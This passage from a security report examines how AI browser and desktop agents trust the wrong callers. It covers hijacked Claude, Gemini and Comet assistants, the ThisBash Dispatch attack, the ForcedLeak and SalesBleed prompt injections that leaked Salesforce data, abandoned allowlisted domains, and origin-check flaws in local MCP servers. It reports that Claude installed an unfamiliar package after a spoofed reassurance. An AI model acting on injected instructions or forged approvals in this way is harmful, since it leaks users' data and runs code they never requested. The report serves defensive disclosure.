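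The instruction that reached the agent now came from Anthropic's own code. Even a check on which program had sent it would have accepted it, because that program passed on a click without identifying who had made it.

Manifold demonstrated the trigger with a short script on claude.ai. In the default mode, the user has to approve the task before the agent reads anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs without approval, and the rating rises to 9.6. The higher rating may overstate the harm. LayerX had noted that a script on the page cannot see what happens in the side panel, so an attacker who starts the Gmail task does not automatically receive the mail.

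Manifold also found that the side panel would start with approvals turned off if its address contained a certain setting. Only the Claude extension could open the panel with that setting, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to use it. Anthropic closed this report as informative, saying the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. That is a fair account of the intended use, but an outside extension had started a session without approvals in version 1.0.70, so Manifold had reason to want the panel to always start in the asking mode.

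Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day, then also closed the report on simulated clicks because it was already tracking the underlying problem as ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June. Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and The Hacker News confirmed this by unpacking the extension. By 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly. People outside the company could not tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming or that Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

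### BragJack: the browser's own assistant

In September the endpoint security company Forever Security demonstrated BragJack, an attack in which one extension could take over AI assistants in five products based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that all five assistants have two main parts. One runs on the vendor's servers and decides what to do. The other runs in the browser, where it can see the screen and carry out actions. The part in the browser accepts commands only from a page on the vendor's site, which is gemini.google.com for Chrome and perplexity.ai for Comet.

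The test extension had two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. Ad blockers use the same kinds of permission. The extension used these permissions to put its own code into the trusted page and send commands as if it were the vendor. The effects depended on what each vendor had connected to the page.

| Product | What the test extension gained | Published fix | Bounty |
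|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera and microphone, screenshots, browser profile | January 2026 (CVE-2026-0628) | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | None listed | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | 2 July 2026 (CVE-2026-55945) | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | None listed | $900 |
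| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | None listed | $600 |

The CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE entry and rest on Forever Security's own account, although all three vendors paid bounties for the reports. A bounty suggests that the vendor took the finding seriously, but it doesn't show that the vendor has fixed the flaw. The researchers reported no attacks outside their own tests.

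Unlike ClaudeBleed, the Chrome flaw lay in the browser's failure to keep extensions out of its Gemini panel. Unit 42 notes in its detailed account of the flaw that Chrome deliberately lets extensions change gemini.google.com in an ordinary tab, where doing so gives them no special powers. The panel loads the same web application, but there the browser connects it to local files, the camera, the microphone and a screenshot function.

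Both copies have the same origin, so no allowlist of callers could have distinguished them. Google had to repair the boundary between extensions and the browser. It received the report on 23 October 2025, reproduced the attack and released a fix in early January 2026. Before the fix, a hostile extension could switch on the camera without asking once the user opened the Gemini panel.

With ClaudeBleed, Chrome's boundaries worked as Google intended. Chrome lets extensions change claude.ai in a tab, and many users want them to, for example to translate the page or block trackers. The Claude extension wrongly treated the page's origin as proof that Anthropic's code or the user had sent the prompt. Google could not fix that without stopping other extensions from working on claude.ai, so that was up to Anthropic.

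This distinction also helps with the other products. If a vendor needs the trusted page only inside its own panel, it can block extensions from the page. If people also use the page in ordinary tabs, and the assistant accepts commands from there, the assistant needs evidence beyond the origin.

Severity scores are a poor guide to which kind of flaw is worse. The US cybersecurity agency CISA scored the Chrome flaw 8.8. The Edge flaw has a score of 4.2, even though it gave the test extension control of the agent. Manifold scored its own finding higher than the Edge flaw, although that finding could only start fixed tasks.

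### ThisBash: from a web page to the desktop

Claude Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can work with files and run commands on a computer. Forever Security found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to the feature. Forever Security published the flaw in November under the name ThisBash.

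An extension that can run scripts on claude.ai works inside the user's signed-in session. Dispatch used the user's login as proof of trust, so it treated the extension's requests as the user's. This worked only if the user was signed in to both the website and the desktop app, with Dispatch turned on, the computer awake and the app open.

The researchers' script sent Claude four prompts asking it to install a software package. Claude questioned the unfamiliar package at first, then went ahead after a reassuring reply that appeared to come from the user. Claude also asked for approval before acting, but the requests appeared in the web page the extension controlled, and the script pressed the approval buttons. The package opened the computer's Calculator app, a harmless way to prove the researchers could run a program. Weizman points out in *ThisBash Escape*, the company's own account, that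 the extension never exceeded its browser permissions.

The researchers warn that, because Dispatch connects devices, an extension on a home computer could reach a work laptop signed in to the same personal account. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), they tested the attack with the browser and desktop app on one computer and only described the version that crosses between two computers. They had, however, seen personal Claude accounts with Dispatch connected across devices on their customers' work computers.

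Anthropic received the report on 14 May and accepted it as valid five days later, but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found itself. According to the researchers, the company told them in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November they said the flaw still worked. The help page at that time did not mention retirement. According to the page, Dispatch was closed to new users, and some existing subscribers could "keep using it for now".

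Weizman argues that retiring Dispatch won't solve the problem, because Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also let a website direct an agent on the user's machine. Forever Security says the same attack works on both, but its report includes no test of either. The claim is a plausible inference from the features' design and has less support than the Dispatch result.

### Can the extension already act as the user?

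A vendor can respond to all of these findings by arguing that the user installed the extension and allowed it to work on claude.ai. On that site, the extension can already read, type and click whatever the user can. Browsers allow this by design, so a site can't reliably distinguish its user from an extension the user has chosen to run. On this view, the security failure happened when the user installed a hostile extension, and the agent's maker can do little about it.

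The argument is persuasive for extensions with broad access. If an ad blocker that runs on every site becomes malicious, it can read the user's webmail without help from an agent. The same objection seems to apply to one part of the ClaudeBleed demonstration. To change the wording around a sharing button, LayerX would apparently have needed a script on that page, and the script could have tried to press the button itself.

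It is weaker when the extension runs only on claude.ai, because the agent gives the extension access to sites that the user never allowed it to access. The table compares what such an extension could do alone with what researchers showed or described it doing through the agent. The extension in the Chrome row is different because its permissions covered web pages and network traffic.

| Finding | What the extension could do alone | What the assistant added |
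|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBleed | Read and change claude.ai | Actions in Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub |
| Simulated click | Read and change claude.ai | Tasks that read Gmail, the latest Google Doc and the calendar |
| Gemini panel in Chrome | Change web pages and network traffic | Local files, camera, microphone and screenshots |
| ThisBash | Use the signed-in session on claude.ai | Running a program on the computer |

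The narrower extension matters because people judge extensions by their permissions. A user might reasonably install a tool that tidies Claude's chat history while refusing it access to their mail. LayerX adds that an extension asking for no special permissions is more likely to pass a store's review.

The defence fails outright for the Gemini panel and ThisBash, because even an extension that works on every website has no general right to read files or run programs on the computer. Weizman accepts that a malicious extension is already "a serious compromise", but argues that permission to interact with a website should not become permission to execute commands. Giving Claude Desktop the power to run commands does not mean the user accepted this risk. They gave it that power for their own requests, and a login on the website does not show that the user made a particular request.

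### Better evidence of what the user wants

The researchers and vendors proposed or shipped several remedies, each of which supplies information that an origin lacks. Some are much harder to apply than others.

The simplest fix is to reject simulated clicks, which Manifold said Anthropic could do with a one-line change. The browser marks whether a click is real, so a script on the page can't simply label its own click genuine. The check would confirm that a user action started the task, whereas a message from claude.ai looks the same whether the user clicked or was away from the computer. It would not confirm that the user understood the button, since another extension can change the words on the page. In the default mode, the approval box would still give the user a second chance to notice the deception.

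Before Anthropic limited requests to nine fixed tasks, anyone who could send a message from claude.ai could ask the agent to do anything it was able to do. Now the worst outcome depends on the most powerful task on the list, which Anthropic can review in advance. Restricting the tasks doesn't verify who made the request, so the choice of tasks is important. A stranger could do little harm by starting a practice exercise. The three tasks that read mail, documents and calendars are more sensitive, and Anthropic could reduce the risk by removing them from the page's list and letting users start them from the side panel.

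An approval is useful evidence only if the program requesting the action can't also give the approval. Approval in the side panel shows that someone looking at the extension's own interface agreed to an action. Dispatch also asked for approval, but it asked inside the page, where the hostile script could answer. VanderSloot asked the WebMCP group for a guarantee that users would see such questions, which addresses a similar weakness.

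LayerX also recommends tying each approval to one specific action and making it valid only once. Permission to open a document would then not cover sharing it. This would have stopped the generic approvals that worked in version 1.0.69. Users would still have to judge whether each action is what they wanted, and those who find the questions tiresome can turn them off. The Hacker News recommends that Claude in Chrome users turn off "Act without asking" and review every extension that can read or change data on claude.ai.

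Two other proposals from LayerX would identify the sender. The Claude extension could accept messages only from other extensions on an approved list, identified by their Chrome extension IDs instead of a web origin. This would establish which program sent a message but prevent claude.ai from sending messages directly. If Anthropic's script then passed along clicks from the page, as it did in the version Manifold tested, the sender would be correctly identified, but the request could still have come from someone else.

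The other proposal is for the page and the Claude extension to share a secret token, which the page would use to sign its requests. The token would be hard to keep secret, because if the page's code can read it, a hostile script running as part of the same page may be able to read it too. Barth gave the same reason against granting privileges to only part of an origin. Signed requests would therefore help most if the token stayed outside the page, for example in the extension, but then the page would need some other way to prove that the user was asking before it could use the token.

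Keeping extensions out of the panel, as Google did, gives the strongest evidence of which code sent a command. If no extension can alter the page in the panel, a command from there probably comes from Google's own application. The same boundary protects the approval requests in Claude's side panel. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, identifies weak isolation between extensions and privileged agents as the flaw that the five BragJack products share. Isolation does not help if the application inside the panel has a cross-site scripting flaw, and it can't protect a page that users expect their extensions to change.

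Dispatch is harder to repair because its purpose is to carry open-ended requests from a user who is away from the computer. Limiting it to nine fixed tasks would remove most of its value. Asking for approval on the computer would stop a script on claude.ai from giving it, but the user is not there to give it either. Anthropic could instead ask in the phone app, which is outside the browser's reach, and show the exact command waiting to run. That would add a step for each risky action, and the user would still have to recognise a dangerous command.

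## Abandoned domains that stay on an allowlist

In the cases so far, each company still controlled the domain on its list, and the problem was other code running there. A domain can also get a new owner while it stays on a list. The new owner then gets the access meant for the old one, without having to find a flaw in any page.

### How a name outlives its owner

Domain Name System (DNS) records tell browsers which machine to contact for each host name. Suppose a bakery rents an online shop from a hosting company and creates a DNS record that points shop.bakery.example to it. The bakery later closes the shop but doesn't delete the record, leaving what researchers call a dangling DNS record. If the hosting company then lets another customer claim shop.bakery.example, that customer controls what visitors see there, which is known as a subdomain takeover.

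*All Your DNS Records Point to Us* (Liu, Hao and Wang, 2016) describes two other ways to lose control of a name. A company may give up a rented cloud server while its DNS record still points to the server's IP address, which the cloud provider may then assign to another customer. Or the record may point to a second domain whose registration has expired, so anyone can buy it. A company can also let its own main domain expire, and whoever buys it gets every host name under it.

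An exact allowlist entry doesn't help in any of these cases, because the origin stays the same when the owner changes. Requiring HTTPS adds little, because a website's certificate doesn't show whether control of the name has changed. Liu and colleagues tested this with a subdomain of the travel agency Travelocity that pointed to an expired domain. After they registered the expired domain, Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate service, issued them a valid certificate for the subdomain.

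The bank in the WebMCP example listed budget.example exactly, and only for its "show balance" tool. If the budgeting company closed and let its domain expire, budget.example would still be on the bank's list. Whoever bought the domain could put up a new budgeting page there and read the balances of visitors who were logged in to the bank. A wildcard like the one behind ShadowPrompt increases the risk, because an attacker would need to take over only one abandoned subdomain.

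### ForcedLeak: an expired domain on Salesforce's list

The best-documented case with an AI agent involves Agentforce, a Salesforce product whose AI agents answer employees' questions about their company's customer records and carry out tasks with them. In July 2025 the security company Noma found that a stranger could make Agentforce leak customer data. Noma's report, *ForcedLeak* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, the first rating was 9.1.

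Agentforce works inside Salesforce's own software and, unlike a browser agent, does not move between websites in the user's logged-in sessions. But employees read its answers in a web page, and that page could load images only from sources listed in its Content Security Policy (CSP), the rules a site sends to the browser about where scripts, images and other resources may come from. A list of image sources also controls where data can go, because an image request can carry information to the server that supplies the image.

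The attack began with a public web form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. Noma submitted an enquiry containing instructions for the agent. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent also followed Noma's instructions. It looked up other potential customers' email addresses and added an image to its answer. The browser's request for the image carried the addresses to a server that Noma controlled.

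The CSP failed to block that request because Noma's server used my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain Salesforce had put on the allowlist. Noma had bought the domain for $5 after its registration expired. The entry was a wildcard, but an exact entry would also have failed, because the buyer of a domain can create any host name under it.

Noma doesn't explain how Salesforce missed the lapse. The list had 22 host entries for images, several nearly identical, which makes one dead entry hard to spot. An expired domain also causes no visible fault if no page still uses it.

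To fix the problem, Salesforce took back the domain. From 8 September 2025, it also enforced a second list, called Trusted URLs, which stops Agentforce from sending output to addresses that are not on it. Noma published its findings on 25 September. Its report describes its own test and mentions no theft by anyone else.

In August Salesforce had also begun to require a person's confirmation before Agentforce took certain actions. Its *Security Advisories* lists password resets and order cancellations among them. The requirement would probably not have stopped ForcedLeak, which only needed the agent to read records and display an image.

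Taking back the domain fixed the vulnerability that Noma had found. The Trusted URLs list is a broader defence, but it has the same weakness, because the domains on it can also change owners. Customers' administrators now have to maintain the list, and TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that they must add every external domain their agents need or risk disrupting the service. They therefore have a strong reason to add entries and much less reason to remove them. In Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, a guide for a related product, the steps for adding an entry include a name and an address but no owner or review date.

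A year later, the security company Zenity got around the Trusted URLs control without using an expired domain. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attack, which Zenity named SalesBleed. It used the same kind of web form but sent the data out through DNS lookups, which the control did not catch. A destination list can only stop traffic that a program checks against it. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce had fully fixed it by 18 August.

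### What carries over to browser agents

Zenity argues that the risk exists wherever an agent reads text from outsiders, can look up sensitive data and displays links or images. Browser agents commonly do all three. The effect of an abandoned domain would depend on which list it was on. On a destination list, the new owner could receive data, as Noma did. On a reach list, the new owner could put a prompt injection on a page the agent is allowed to open. The domain would be most dangerous on a caller list, because the new owner could instruct the agent directly, as in ShadowPrompt.

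None of these studies or disclosures documents a takeover of a domain on a browser agent's own allowlist. The nearest agent case involves "skills", which are instruction files that users add to an agent. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found 349 skills containing example web addresses that led to scam sites. The skills' authors presumably used these addresses as placeholders without checking who owned the domains. The domains were not allowlist entries, so the finding shows only that agents' files already contain domains that the files' authors don't control.

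### How common abandoned names are

The older measurements cover ordinary websites. In 2016, Liu and colleagues looked for dangling records among the subdomains of popular, university and government sites. They counted a case as confirmed only if they could show that an outsider could take over the abandoned resource. A larger 2021 study by Squarcina and colleagues also examined how a taken-over subdomain could undermine CSP, cross-origin resource sharing and messages between windows.

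| Study | Sample | Vulnerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | 10,000 popular domains | 277 | 2.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | 2,700 .edu domains | 52 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2016 | 1,700 .gov domains | 6 | 0.4% |
| Squarcina and colleagues, 2021 | 50,000 popular domains | 887 | 1.8% |

These figures are old, and hosting companies may have changed their checks since. They were also probably too low even then. Liu and colleagues confirmed 791 cases in all, including some among main domains, and found 5,982 more that they considered probable but could not confirm.

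More than 90% of the cases in the 2016 study had been open to takeover for over a year, and some for as long as seven years. Most of the expired domains that Liu and colleagues found could be registered for less than $12 a year. They registered eight, and after about three months only one owner had contacted them about it.

Liu and colleagues could not tell how many of the names attackers had already taken. *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) addresses that question by examining real abuse of abandoned cloud resources. It also cites an earlier scan that found dangling records on about 10,000 subdomains of the million most popular sites.

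A newer study, *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker, Sommese and Heidemann, 2026), measures a related problem that is closer to how an allowlist works. The researchers studied systems that check who owns a domain and then link something else to it, such as a right to publish software. They call a link a "zombie" if it stays valid after that owner has lost the domain. Allowlist entries can go stale in the same way, although the researchers did not study allowlists.

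Systems that rely on domain ownership check it at different times. Maven Central, a public library of Java software, checks once, when a publisher claims a name based on its domain. The older version of the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which links domains to cryptocurrency wallets, also checks once. Website certificates expire after a fixed period. The newer version of ENS checks the domain's DNS record every time someone uses the link.

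| When the system checks ownership | What it links to a domain | Share of links that are stale |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Cryptocurrency wallets (older ENS) | Just under a quarter (425 of 1,882) |
| Once | Java software names (Maven Central) | 15.2% (4,842 of 31,853) |
| At issue, with an expiry date | Website certificates for new domains | About 2.7% |
| At every use | Cryptocurrency wallets (newer ENS) | None, by design |

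The rows are not strictly comparable. The certificate sample covers about six months and only newly registered domains, while Maven Central has accumulated stale names for some twenty years. The researchers also looked for changes in registration, so they missed domains that were sold without a new registration. Even so, the difference between checking once and checking again is large. This is because most of the lapses in the two systems that check once came from owners who didn't renew, and such lapses add up every year.

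An allowlist entry that a developer approves once and never revisits resembles the first two rows. The share of stale entries would depend on the list's age and whose domains were on it, and nobody appears to have measured this for agents.

### The largest earlier test of allowlists

Salesforce's list of image sources was part of a CSP, a mechanism researchers had tested on a very large scale nine years earlier. Developers also use CSP to limit the harm from cross-site scripting, by listing the hosts from which a page may load scripts. In theory, an attacker who finds a flaw in the page still can't load a script from any other host.

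In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google found Content Security Policies on 1,680,867 hosts in a search engine's collection of about 100 billion pages on more than a billion host names. Using automatic checks, they determined that an attacker who had already found a cross-site scripting flaw could get around 94.72% of the distinct policies.

*We Broke all CSPs and You Won’t Believe What Happened Next!*, a later conference talk on the same work, reports that an attacker could bypass 75.81% of policies because of their allowlists. The remaining failures, about 19% of policies, had other causes. The main problem with the lists was that a permitted host often offered something an attacker could use to run a script, even though its owner was honest and still in control.

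A case from January 2026 shows the same weakness in a destination list. According to the software developer Simon Willison, an attacker could have used the AI assistant in the email program Superhuman to send private mail to a Google Form. Superhuman's CSP allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and Google Forms stores data that arrives in a request. Google still controlled the host, but the host had uses beyond the one Superhuman approved it for.

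In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to track the content security policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over time. They found that attackers could bypass even lists that looked secure, because some entries named expired domains or contained typos. A mistyped entry can name a domain that nobody has ever registered, so an attacker can get on the list by buying it, without waiting for a registration to lapse.

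The Google researchers proposed that sites stop listing hosts for scripts. Instead, the site's server can generate a new random value, called a nonce, each time it sends a page and attach it to the scripts that should run. The browser refuses scripts without the nonce, and an attacker who injects a script can't guess it. A site can also list a script's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content. The proposal adds a keyword, "strict-dynamic", which lets an approved script load others without the developer listing their hosts.

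A hash protects better than a nonce against an abandoned domain, because a script that the new owner has changed no longer matches the hash. A nonce approves the instruction to load a script, so if that instruction points to an expired domain, the browser will run whatever the new owner supplies. Neither would have stopped ForcedLeak, where no script from the expired domain ran. A destination list is harder to replace than a list of script sources, because an agent may need to send output to many places that a developer can't hash in advance.

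### Keeping a list current

A company can best prevent a subdomain takeover by deleting the DNS record before it gives up the service the record points to. Hosting companies can help by requiring proof of ownership before a customer claims a name. In 2016, most of the popular services that Liu and colleagues examined did not require it, and *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) reports weak checks at some content delivery networks, which serve copies of websites from many locations. But a developer who puts another company's domain on an allowlist cannot make that company or its host take these precautions.

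Moorey's *The Hidden Threat of Dangling DNS Records* recommends keeping one inventory of DNS records, naming a person or application responsible for each, and scanning regularly for records that point to nothing. A developer could at least manage an allowlist the same way and note what each entry is for. Someone reviewing Salesforce's 22 image hosts could then have asked whether any page still needed my-salesforce-cms.com.

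The inventory has to include suppliers' domains, because an organisation can keep complete records of its own domains and still miss an expired one that it relies on. CircleID's *An Expired DMARC Reporting Domain Exposed the Security Telemetry of 80 Organizations* describes a Dutch IT provider whose domain expired while 80 organisations still listed it in their email settings as a destination for security reports. Researchers who registered the domain received data on 41,149 messages in one month.

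The argument for giving each entry an expiry date is that reviews depend on someone doing them. The certificate figures support this. Issuers can revoke a certificate early, but of the stale certificates in the 2026 study that had expired or been revoked, only 4.3% were revoked. The rest lasted until they expired, typically after about 75 days, since most were valid for 90. Let's Encrypt plans to cut the validity period to 45 days by 2027.

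If allowlist entries expire, an agent stops working with a legitimate partner when nobody renews the partner's entry. An administrator who has to renew dozens at once may also approve them all without checking them. If the list ships inside a browser extension, as Claude's did, removals don't take effect until users update, unless the extension fetches the list from its maker's server.

Checking at every use goes further. In the newer version of ENS, more than 10,000 links stopped working automatically after their DNS records disappeared. All of them would have stayed valid under the older design. An allowlist, though, has to check that the domain still belongs to the owner the developer approved, not just that it is active, because an abandoned domain becomes active again as soon as somebody buys it.

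An allowlist's operator can record each domain's registration date and suspend the entry if the date changes. Under common endings such as .com, an expired domain typically goes through about 80 days of grace periods before the registry deletes it, so a monthly check would usually give some warning. This would miss a domain that was sold privately. It would also miss the bakery's shop, because the registration of bakery.example never lapsed. Cloud providers can also give an abandoned address to another customer immediately.

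A stronger check would have the partner sign its requests with a private key, while the agent's developer stored the matching public key with the allowlist entry. Someone who bought the domain or claimed the subdomain would not have the private key. The partner would need to keep that key off the abandoned service, and both companies would have to plan for replacing it. For a destination list, the developer would have to verify the recipient before any data left, because a signature on the reply would come too late.

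## Reflected and unchecked origins in local tool servers

Keeping a list of trusted origins up to date helps only if a program checks each request against the list. Web servers do this in their own code, and many do it wrong, either by skipping the check or by approving whatever origin the request names. These old mistakes now matter for agents because many agents call tools through small servers on the user's own computer. A web page can often reach those servers, and some of them can read files or run commands.

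### How a server ends up approving everyone

In cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), the request's Origin header contains the page's origin, and the server's reply can contain only one permitted origin or the wildcard `*`. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *We Still Don't Have Secure Cross-Domain Requests*, trace many security mistakes to this limit. A server that permits several origins has to check the origin of each request and generate a matching reply, usually with code that the site's own developers wrote.

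The easiest code to write copies the request's Origin header into the reply, which researchers call reflecting the origin. Suppose accounts.example.com is meant to share customers' details with only shop.example.com and help.example.com.

| Page that asks | Reply from a server that checks its list | Reply from a server that reflects |
|---|---|---|
| https://shop.example.com | Permits https://shop.example.com | Permits https://shop.example.com |
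| https://help.example.com | Permits https://help.example.com | Permits https://help.example.com |
| https://unrelated.example.net | Permits no one | Permits https://unrelated.example.net |

A developer who tests only with the two partners sees identical replies from both servers, so the second server appears to have an allowlist. The browser can't detect the mistake either, because the origin in the reply exactly matches the page's origin.

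Reflecting the request's origin can do more harm than allowing every origin with a wildcard (`*`). Browsers don't let a page read a wildcard response if the request carried cookies, so a wildcard exposes only data the server returns without them. A reflecting server names the requesting site explicitly, so if it also permits cookies, any website can read what the server would show the logged-in user.

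Some developers made this mistake without writing any faulty code. Chen and colleagues examined 11 popular frameworks, which are ready-made code for handling these requests. If a developer asked for a star together with cookies, eight of the frameworks reflected the origin instead, without warning. Browsers forbid the combination the developer asked for, but the reflected origin worked for every website. Three frameworks, Tomcat, Yii and Go-CORS, changed this after the researchers reported it.

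Chen and colleagues also measured how common the mistakes were on the 50,000 most popular websites and their subdomains. Of 481,589 subdomains that used CORS, 15,902 (3.3%) reflected any origin. Another 10.4% compared the origin with a trusted name incorrectly. For instance, a server that accepts every name ending in "example.com" also accepts notexample.com, which anyone could register. In all, 27.5% had insecure settings, including servers that trusted unencrypted pages or all of their own subdomains.

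Golinelli, Arshad and colleagues repeated the earlier study in *Mind the CORS*, testing home pages and login pages from an April 2023 ranking of websites. Of the 6,862 sites that used CORS, 2,014 (29.4%) had at least one flaw, including 655 (9.5% of the sites using CORS) that reflected any origin. The earlier study counted subdomains and this one counted sites, so the figures don't establish that reflection has become more common since 2018.

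Many of the flaws did not expose private data. Only 157 sites had a flaw that any attacker could use, permitted cookies, and left those cookies available to requests from other sites. The researchers tried the attack with test accounts on 30 sites and succeeded on 21. Cookie rules had protected many of the others, but those rules do not protect a local tool server that requires no login.

### Why web pages can reach a local server

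Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools, unlike WebMCP's, run on a server, which can be on the user's own computer. A local server might let an agent search the user's files or control a browser. It typically listens on a loopback address such as 127.0.0.1 (localhost), which only programs on the same computer can reach. But the browser is one of those programs, and it runs scripts from every site the user visits.

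CORS alone doesn't protect the server, because simple requests arrive even when the page can't read the reply, and an attacker who wants to run a command may not need the reply. The server therefore has to check the origin and reject requests from origins that aren't allowed before doing anything else.

Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification for servers that clients contact over HTTP, requires servers to validate the Origin header on every incoming connection and refuse requests whose origin is invalid. The specification also recommends that local servers listen only on the loopback address and authenticate all connections.

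The specification requires the Origin check to prevent DNS rebinding, an attack that makes the browser treat a local server as part of the attacker's site. The user opens a page on the attacker's domain, say attacker.example.net. The attacker then changes the domain's DNS record to point to 127.0.0.1, so the page's next request to its own site goes to a server on the user's computer. An origin includes the host name but not the IP address, so the browser treats the page and the local server as the same origin and lets the page read the reply. Unlike the buyer of an abandoned domain, the attacker uses an untrusted name and points it at a machine that accepts requests from its own programs.

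The Origin check works because the browser still labels the request with the attacker's name, so a local server that accepts only localhost can refuse it. But the browser omits the Origin header when a page loads something from its own origin, and after the rebinding it treats the local server as the page's own origin. Servers can close this gap by also checking the Host header, which carries the hostname the browser used in the request, here attacker.example.net.

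Many developers build their servers on a shared library, so one unsafe default can affect all of them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the TypeScript MCP library left its DNS rebinding protection off by default until version 1.24.0. The Rust library had the same weakness until April 2026, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx*. *CVE-2026-81092* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the Go library mcp-go did not check the Host header before version 0.56.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Playwright MCP server, which lets an agent operate a browser, did not validate the Origin header before version 0.0.40.

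### Where the checks failed

Five publicly recorded flaws in agent software came from different mistakes. Some products did not check the origin, and others had checks that were too loose or accepted every origin.

| Product | What was wrong | What a hostile web page could gain | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector | No check on callers | Running commands on the computer | Before 0.14.1 |
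| Claude Code extension for VS Code | No check on callers | Reading files, and running code in limited cases | 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 |
| OpenClaw | No check on where a token went | Control of the agent | Before 2026.1.29 |
| PraisonAI | Check too loose | Use of the agent's tools | Before 4.6.58 |
| Langflow | Every origin admitted, with cookies | Account takeover and running code | Up to 1.6.9 |

#### MCP Inspector

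Developers use MCP Inspector to test MCP servers. It has a web page and a background program, the proxy, which starts the server under test. Starting a server means running a command, so anyone who could send the proxy a request could run programs on the computer. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of authentication between the page and the proxy.

The security company Tenable, whose researcher the advisory credits, found that the proxy also explicitly allowed every origin with a wildcard (`*`). A wildcard doesn't let websites read replies that depend on cookies, but the proxy required no cookies or other proof of identity. Tenable rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 because a developer only had to visit a hostile website while the tool was running.

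The proxy also accepted connections from other computers on the same network. An Origin check would have stopped the websites but not those computers, because programs on them can put any value in the header. Version 0.14.1, released on 13 June 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), addressed both routes. It requires a secret token for each session, listens only on the developer's computer and trusts only the Inspector's own local origins.

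#### The Claude Code editor extension

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which developers run in a terminal. Its code editor extension lets the agent work with the files a developer has open. To connect the agent to the editor, the extension ran a local server that used a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages.

The same-origin policy does not restrict WebSocket connections, as Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains. The extension therefore had to check origins itself, but it accepted connections from any origin. Listening only on the loopback address did not keep out the hostile page, which ran in a browser on the same computer. The server's varying port number also gave little protection.

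NVD's *CVE-2025-52882 Detail* classifies the flaw as missing origin validation. In VS Code and editors based on it, a hostile page could read any file. It could run code only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. In JetBrains editors, a page could learn only which files were open, what the user had selected and which syntax errors the editor had found.

Anthropic fixed the flaw with a token, and Datadog's analysis of the patch mentions no list of origins. The extension stores the token in a file on the computer, and Claude Code sends it when it connects. A web page can't normally read that file. The token also keeps out any program that doesn't have it, which an origin list could not do.

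#### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's computer and can work with files and run commands. A program called the gateway passes it instructions, and the user operates it through a control page in the browser. Unlike the two Anthropic tools, OpenClaw already had a token.

The control page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it, connected immediately and sent the stored token. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a crafted link could name an attacker's server instead. With the token, the attacker could connect to the user's real gateway, weaken the agent's safety settings and run commands. Making the gateway listen only on the loopback address did not prevent the theft, because the user's browser made the outgoing connection.

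The page needed an allowlist of addresses to which it could send the token. SonicWall, a network security company, confirms that the vulnerable versions had no such list for the gateway's address. Checking the Origin header of incoming requests would not have stopped the page from sending out the token.

OpenClaw's later advisories concern incoming connections. OSV's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) describes how a web page could get past the gateway's origin checks and its limit on login attempts and guess the password. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) records another flaw, which let untrusted websites obtain administrator access when the gateway relied on a separate proxy to authenticate users. OpenClaw had an origin check in both cases, but some connections bypassed it.

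#### PraisonAI and Langflow

PraisonAI, a system for running teams of agents, compared the origin with a list but accepted any origin that began with a listed entry, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-55529* (2026). An attacker could therefore pass the check by registering a domain and creating a host name under it that began with "localhost". Chen and colleagues had described this matching mistake eight years earlier.

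Langflow, a platform for building agents, came closest to reflecting origins. NVD's *CVE-2025-34291 Detail* describes a configuration that allowed every origin and permitted cookies, and a login cookie that browsers would send with requests from other sites. Browsers don't accept the wildcard `*` when cookies are permitted, so the server presumably replied with the caller's own origin, as the frameworks in the 2018 study did.

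### What the Origin header can't prove

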